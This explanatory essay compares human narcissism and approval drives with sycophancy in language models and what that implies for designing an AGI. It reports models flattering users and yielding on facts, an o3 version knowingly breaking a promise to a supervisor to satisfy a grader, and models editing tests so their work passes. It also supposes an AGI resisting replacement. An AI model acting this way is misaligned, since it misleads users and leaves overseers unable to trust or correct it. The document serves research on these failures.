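If narcissists depend on admiration, their self-esteem should rise and fall with other people's reactions. Earlier studies disagreed about this, and the distinction between narcissistic admiration and rivalry helps to explain why. In *Puffed up but shaky selves*, Geukes, Nestler and colleagues (2017) tracked the self-esteem of 596 people across three studies, over moments, days or weeks. People high in admiration had high and fairly steady self-esteem. People high in rivalry had lower, less stable self-esteem, which fell especially after they felt left out.

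Vulnerable narcissism is also associated with fragility. In *Contingent Self-Esteem and Narcissism* (Edershile, Jensen and Wright, 2025), 862 people reported their moods and self-esteem during daily life. Bad moods and low self-esteem went together slightly more closely in people high in vulnerable narcissism. *Day by day on display* (Șurariu, Carnelley and Hart, 2026) followed 154 social media users. When posts brought fewer new relationships than people had hoped for, those high in vulnerable narcissism suffered more. This fits the earlier finding that self-esteem changes with the gap between the approval people expect and what they get.

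The instability doesn't seem to extend to narcissists' emotions in general. Scharbert reports in *Are the narcissists you know happy and emotionally healthy and stable?* that their emotional states don't fluctuate more strongly or more often than other people's.

Sensitivity to an audience may be a trait of its own. In *Narcissistic Status Pursuit in Everyday Social Life*, Kroencke, Kuper and colleagues (2023) collected more than 54,000 reports from 1,462 people about how much status others seemed to give them and how they felt and behaved. People differed considerably in how strongly they reacted to this perceived status, and the differences were stable over time. Narcissism was related to only some of these differences.

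### Byrnes's guess about the disorder

Byrnes suggests that people with narcissistic personality disorder have unusually strong bodily arousal in response to someone else's attention, such as eye contact. He calls this hypothesis very speculative and has mostly not published it. In his theory, arousal multiplies the reward from approval, so both praise and criticism would affect people with the disorder more than they affect other people. He thinks that if the arousal were strong enough to be unpleasant, a person might learn to avoid attention, which could lead to autism instead. He also suggests that psychopaths have a weak approval drive because their arousal is unusually low.

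He points out that patients with the disorder don't necessarily think they are wonderful, but feel terrible if they don't. He also says that they score no higher than other people on the standard narcissism questionnaire. A reader replied that the questionnaire's statements are mostly about boastfulness, and that a questionnaire about vulnerable narcissism might distinguish patients from other people.

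Byrnes's hypothesis fits people who crave praise and can't bear criticism. It fits everyday narcissistic admiration less well, because people high in this trait enjoy an audience without being especially fragile, whereas a single multiplier should increase both their enjoyment and their fragility. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about the disorder, but explaining the milder trait would require something more. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing how people with and without the disorder react physically to eye contact.

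The same reader described a very strong wish to be liked but almost no guilt or concern for others. Byrnes thought the reader might feel guilt without noticing it. One person's account is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that a strong approval drive automatically brings kindness.

### Upbringing and genes

The psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut attributed narcissism to parents who respond too little to a child's need for admiration, while others attribute it to parents who treat the child as superior. In a study published in 2015, Eddie Brummelman and colleagues followed 565 Dutch children aged 7 to 11, with four rounds of questionnaires six months apart. Children became more narcissistic if their parents overvalued them. A lack of parental warmth didn't predict narcissism, though warmth did predict higher self-esteem.

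This favours the second account, but parents also pass on genes, and the study couldn't separate the two influences. Twin studies try to do so by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences, is:

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

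If a trait's correlation were 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins, its heritability would be 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 40%. For narcissistic personality disorder, Norwegian studies led by Svenn Torgersen produced estimates ranging from about a quarter to nearly four-fifths, depending on the sample and the method. In 2014, Yu Luo and colleagues studied 304 pairs of Chinese twins and estimated heritability at 23% for grandiosity and 35% for entitlement. They found that the genetic influences on the two traits were mostly separate.

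Byrnes generally prefers to explain personality differences by the strength of innate drives, partly because of twin evidence. But he accepts that a disposition can work through experience. Someone born sensitive to humiliation might be scarred by an incident that another child would forget. Twin studies therefore don't rule out effects of childhood experience, and high heritability wouldn't show that the inherited difference was in how people react to attention.

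### How strong the drive should be

An ideal AGI would care about other people's judgement without depending on it. The human evidence suggests that its designers would need several settings for the drive for approval, because people who want admiration equally strongly can differ in how they take criticism. Choosing a single strength somewhere between a people-pleaser's and a psychopath's would therefore probably not be enough.

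Suppose an AGI can show Dana a draft and expects 3 units of praise and 2 of criticism. Let s be the strength of its drive, and d how much worse a unit of criticism feels than a unit of praise feels good. The reward for showing her the draft is:

s × (3 − 2d)

If d is 1, the reward is s, so the AGI wants Dana's comments. If d is 2, the reward is −s, and it would rather hide the draft. Strengthening the drive makes this worse. Weakening it would let other motives win, such as a wish to get the flood wall right, but the AGI would also care less about Dana's praise. Lowering d solves the problem more directly, although if d were zero, the AGI wouldn't mind her criticism.

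People also want different things from an audience. People-pleasers mostly want acceptance, while narcissists want status. *Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which some kinds of narcissism led people to seek status, and gaining it seemed to increase their narcissism, so getting status may make narcissists want more of it. If an AGI had a similar loop, its desire for approval might not stay at the strength its designers chose.

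People also differ in how well they understand their audience. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game. The adult says twice that he doesn't care but watches anyway, and the boy thanks him heartily. The boy badly wants approval, but assumes that everyone shares his excitement. A stronger drive for approval would make him ask more often, but wouldn't make him better at noticing when people are bored.

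These traits aren't fully independent. Admiration and rivalry tend to occur together, and people who depend heavily on approval tend to have lower self-esteem. An AGI's designers would want it to have a strong interest in others' judgement but little distress at criticism, and this combination may still be possible. People high in admiration and low in rivalry come closest to it, but they also want to be special, and a powerful AGI that wanted this could be dangerous.

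More importantly, these studies mostly measured how people felt about criticism and rarely measured whether they used it well. A better experiment would give people ten correct criticisms of their work and ten mistaken ones. Someone who uses criticism well might accept eight of the correct ones and two of the mistaken ones, while a people-pleaser might accept nine of each and a defensive narcissist one of each. Researchers could then look for the traits associated with the first pattern.

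A level of desire for approval that works well in humans might not suit an AGI. Questionnaire scores only compare people with one another, so "one standard deviation above average" doesn't translate into a number in a reward function. The effect of a given level also depends on a person's other desires, and on friends and bosses who push back. As *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* points out, an AGI would grow up under very different conditions.

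The number of conversations also matters. A person who has twenty conversations a day and slightly distorts the truth to please someone in 1% of them does so about once every five days. An AGI with the same habit and a million conversations a day would do so 10,000 times a day. Among friends this is ordinary tact, but a town that took all its engineering advice from one such AGI could end up with a flood wall that was too low.

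## Language-model sycophancy compared with an innate approval drive

Language models often tell people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them, which researchers call sycophancy. This behavior resembles the people-pleasing that an approval drive might cause in an AGI, and researchers can already study it. But nobody has written an approval drive into a language model, so what AGI designers can learn from its sycophancy depends on what causes it.

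### Agreeing, praising and excusing

Suppose Dana, the town engineer, tells a sycophantic chatbot that the river peaks at four metres, when the recorded peak is five. The chatbot accepts her figure. If she shows it a muddled report, it calls the report clear and thorough. If she mentions that she let a junior colleague take the blame for her own mistake, it tells her that anyone would have done the same.

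Giving way on facts is the easiest form of sycophancy to measure, because there is a right answer. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how readily models excuse bad conduct by comparing 11 models with people. The models were given requests for advice, which included posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. When the researchers presented each side of the same quarrel separately, the models told both parties they weren't at fault in 48% of cases.

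In a second study that year, Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy on 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings will therefore reward sycophantic answers despite their harmful effects.

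The different forms of sycophancy may not have a single cause. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in them that corresponds to a particular behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues reported in 2025 that agreeing with a user's mistake and praising a user too much have separate directions, and that they could strengthen or weaken either behaviour without affecting the other. This separation is a little surprising if both behaviours come from one desire to be liked, though one desire could produce several habits.

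### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the chatbots they tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its correct answer. The researchers also found that, in the human comparisons companies use for training, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. Both raters and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

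Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias of this kind could grow. The standard reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a user believes something false, and raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the user 55% of the time. The formula gives 55% when the difference in scores is 0.2, so the reward model learns to score agreement 0.2 higher. Training then changes the probability of each answer:

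new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores and away from the original model. If the original model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing were 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and training multiplies those odds by e^(0.2β).

| β | How often the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
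| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Although the raters were almost evenly split, hard enough training makes the model agree nearly every time. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction instead, training with a β of 10 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

Shapira and colleagues also show that training can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but the most charming tenth score 3, so agreeing answers average only 0.3. With a β of 0.5, training lowers agreement from 20% to 17%. With a β of 2, it raises agreement to 58%, because harder training favours the highest scores more strongly. A company that checked its model after gentle training could conclude that the reward was safe and then train harder.

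Training can only strengthen agreement that the model already shows. If the original model is so sure of a fact that it never agrees with a mistake about it, training has no agreement to strengthen. Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement, and that the resulting differences in reward changed the models' behaviour in every setup they tried.

The best-known case of sycophancy outside the laboratory is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, after users complained that ChatGPT had begun to praise almost anything they proposed. OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers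 had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

OpenAI has since reported less sycophancy in its models. The system card for GPT-5, its safety report of August 2025, gave the model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying ones. OpenAI has also reported substantial improvements on a broader set of beneficial traits between o3, released in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Thinking, released a year later. OpenAI produced these figures for its own models, and they are little evidence about flattery that its tests don't cover.

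### Sycophancy without an approver

Sycophancy can also spread when nobody rewards agreement. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population, also describes reinforcement learning. For a trait that anyone can judge from the answer alone, it is:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

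The score s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a user's hint, so s is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. If a training step makes the hint-following answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so hint-following rises from 50% to 60% of answers. Under the equation, hint-following can increase without being rewarded directly, as long as it correlates with whatever earns reward.

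Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options, and the model earned reward only for the right answer. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version of the training. They then measured how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers towards it on 512 other questions. The equation closely predicted how this shift changed during training. If users are usually right, deferring to them usually earns reward, so a model could learn to defer even when they are wrong.

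How common a behaviour is at the start also affects what reinforcement learning does to it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasting this effect from how often the model shows the behaviour after training on example answers and how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives. In each batch of training, the push towards the behaviour is proportional to the product of these two quantities. If mild flattery appears in 20% of answers and scores 0.1 above average, its push is 0.02. Bluntness that appears in 1% of answers and scores 0.5 above average gets a push of only 0.005. Flattery therefore grows faster at first, although each blunt answer scores higher.

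### Learning to please the grader

Much recent training uses automatic graders instead of human raters, for example to check whether a program passes its tests. A model trained this way might learn to do the task or to satisfy the grader, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells them apart by changing what models believe about the grader.

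The researchers trained a model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals describing what the grader rewarded, because stating this in the prompt might have revealed the test. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. The documents gave the two opposite preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as everyone's. A second copy of the model was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy used single quotation marks 80% of the time and the second did so 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

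Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of one OpenAI o3 training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They also tested conflicts between the grader and users, and between the grader and an invented European law. On average across 14 coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. The models' preferences between leadership, users and the law changed comparatively little, so they hadn't simply become more obedient to authority.

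A further experiment used honesty instead of quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its task. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that the leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
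|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated broken promises as failures, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and broke its promise. Its reasoning described this as "explicit deception".

The effect was also stronger in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with a reward that depended only on passing tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour on a question of coding style rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

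This is good evidence that one training run made a model more sensitive to what its grader would reward, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

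In theory, training runs might differ because some use more varied tasks than others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for which traits spread in reinforcement learning and why. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts. It can practise a trick specific to each kind of task 100 times if there are ten kinds, but only once if there are 1,000. In both cases, it can practise working out what the grader rewards on every attempt.

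*Physics of RL* earlier used a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Flattery is a narrower strategy because it helps only where somebody can enjoy it. If this hypothesis is right, adding mathematics and programming to a chatbot's training should favour guessing what the grader will reward over flattering people.

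A model's efforts to satisfy a grader can also have very little to do with wanting people's approval. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo, agrees that the "grader" in models' reasoning isn't a human who might approve or disapprove, and adds that it doesn't seem to be some other human authority either. In coding tasks, models sometimes search their files for an actual grading program.

### The two cases side by side

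| | Human approval drive, on Byrnes's account | Sycophancy in language models |
|---|---|---|
| When the reward acts | Throughout life, perhaps thousands of times a day | In training, and usually not in conversations with users |
| What computes it | Innate circuits that respond to a person's own thoughts about others | A separate program that scores the finished answer |
| What the learner wants | Approval, and to be the kind of person who gets it | Possibly nothing, if it only has habits that once earned reward |
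| Whose approval counts | Mostly that of people who seem friendly and important | That of hired raters, users who click a button, or an automatic grader |
| Pride and self-image | Central to why people behave well alone | No clear sign beyond what a model could copy from human text |

A chatbot usually gets no reward for flattering a user, because the company has stopped training it. If every user began to hate flattery tomorrow, the chatbot would go on flattering new users until they objected or the company trained it again. A person with an approval drive would feel the change immediately and learn from it. Companies do use conversations and ratings to train later models, though, so a user's thumbs-up may reward the chatbot's successor.

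The source of the reward matters less for flattery than the table suggests. A reward model that scores only the finished answer rewards a convincing falsehood as readily as the truth, and so does the circuit that Byrnes proposes for people. The main difference is that the human circuit can also penalise a lie while the person is still planning it, which ordinary preference training does not do.

The source of approval also differs. People care much more about some opinions than others, whereas the models in Cheng's study took whichever side of a quarrel the user was on. The raters who shaped the model's behaviour are absent from the conversation. If the model seeks approval at all, it could be seeking the user's approval or high grades from the training process, and a response that pleases the user might have been graded poorly in training.

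The hardest comparison to settle is whether a language model has anything like pride. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that Approval Reward is the main reason people distinguish between their urges and the desires they endorse. Someone may want sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they enjoyed it, and can then work against the urge. Byrnes expects that an AGI with a similar drive might change its behaviour a lot after reflecting on its desires, while an AGI without one would mostly just pursue its existing desires more effectively.

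A flatterer with an approval drive might therefore be ashamed of flattering and try to stop. A language model will often apologise if a user accuses it of flattery, but a sycophantic model would apologise whether or not the accusation was fair. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on nearly every question, so a confession from such a model is poor evidence of shame.

### What sycophancy is evidence of

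Chatbots and human people-pleasers fail in similar ways, by endorsing bad plans and hiding bad news, so sycophancy might be an early look at what an approval drive would do. But similar behaviour can have different causes. The arithmetic experiment rewarded correct answers and had no approver, and the equation behind it explains how deference could spread anyway. Sycophantic models also lack most of the features that made the human drive seem promising for an AGI, such as a reward that acts on plans and a lasting preference for some approvers over others. Their failures therefore don't rule out that pride would restrain flattery.

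Sycophancy might instead be just what behaviourist reward produces when raters like agreement. This explains its growth well. The preference formula predicts it, OpenAI blamed a change in rewards for the GPT-4o episode, and in experiments, models trained on simulated users' feedback behaved even worse within a few rounds. But such a reward doesn't explain where the first flattering answers came from, since training can only strengthen what a model already does.

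Imitation could explain those, as Byrnes suggests for approval-seeking behaviour in general. Human text is full of people flattering bosses, reassuring friends and agreeing with customers. The evidence on models before preference training is mixed. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models tended to repeat the political views implied by a user's introduction, and did so about as much before preference training as after. In 2023, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test on OpenAI models without that training and found no sycophancy at any size.

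Imitation and reward together most plausibly explain sycophancy in language models. Models learn from human text how to flatter, and training then makes flattery more or less common depending on what the graders prefer. *Beam Model Technical Report* forecasts other behaviours in the same way, from their starting frequency and their advantage under the reward. If this explanation is right, sycophancy is strong evidence that rewarding a system for pleasing people encourages flattery, which is a warning for anyone designing an approval drive. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a drive could also produce pride, because nobody has tried to give language models the mechanism that Byrnes thinks pride needs.

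Researchers could test this account by training two models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text with as much flattery as possible removed, and then giving both the same preference training. If models flatter because they imitate their training text, the second model should flatter less at first and take longer to learn to flatter.

Another experiment would adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used. One copy of a chatbot would read documents in which users want blunt correction but graders reward agreement, and another copy would read documents in which the reverse is true. If the first copy agreed with users' mistakes 70% of the time and the second 30%, that would suggest that the model's answers depend on what graders reward. The opposite result would suggest that they depend on what users want. If both copies agreed 50% of the time, the flattery would look like a habit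 that doesn't depend on either, though the copies might also have failed to learn what the documents said.

A chatbot that follows its users' wishes might be trying to help them rather than win their approval. To distinguish these motives, researchers could ask it to assess a user's report privately, for an editor only. A model that wanted the user to like it would have no reason to flatter her there, while one with a habit of praising reports might do so anyway. However, a model may recognise the test and behave as it thinks the researchers want.

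### Whether the remedies would carry over

OpenAI's simplest remedy was to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. That worked because the company had kept a copy and the model couldn't prevent the change. An AGI that wanted to keep its admirers would have a reason to resist being replaced, so its designers couldn't count on being able to restore an earlier version.

A more precise remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.2 from the score of every agreeing answer would cancel the raters' bias. The model would still agree with the false belief 20% of the time, as it did before training. Programmers could in principle add a similar penalty to an AGI's reward function. But to penalise agreement only when Dana is wrong, they would have to know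 when she is wrong, and an AGI would often be working on questions that nobody else could settle.

Engineers can also adjust the model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with what they called persona vectors. They found the vector for sycophancy by taking the difference between the model's average activations when it was flattering and when it wasn't. Subtracting the vector while the model was writing made it flatter less, though this could also make the model less capable. Adding the vector during training and stopping afterwards worked better. Because the vector already shifted the model towards flattery, the model learned less flattery from the training data.

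This would be harder in an AGI that kept learning. Soubki and colleagues point out that a model may represent the same trait in a different direction as training continues, so researchers may have to find the direction again at each stage. Byrnes's proposal to label an AGI's concepts of human emotion has the same weakness.

Training a model on examples of honest disagreement changes its habits directly. OpenAI reports that mixing a small amount of training on beneficial traits into an ordinary training run improved behaviour in situations the training hadn't covered. An improvement like that can last in a chatbot whose training has ended, but it might not last in an AGI with an approval drive, which would receive new reward each time its flattery succeeded.

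Suppose honesty training reduced an AGI's flattery to 5% of its answers, and each day of approval then raised the odds of flattery by 1%. After a year the odds would be about 38 times as high, and the AGI would flatter people in two out of three answers. For the training's effect to last, something would have to counteract the increase every day, such as pride in being honest or people who reliably disliked flattery.

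Testing is the remedy most likely to carry over to an AGI. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking models for reward-seeking throughout training, because training meant to improve a model's abilities can produce it as a side effect. A company can finish these checks before releasing a chatbot. An AGI that kept learning from people's approval would keep changing after release, so its designers would have to keep testing it for as long as they used it.
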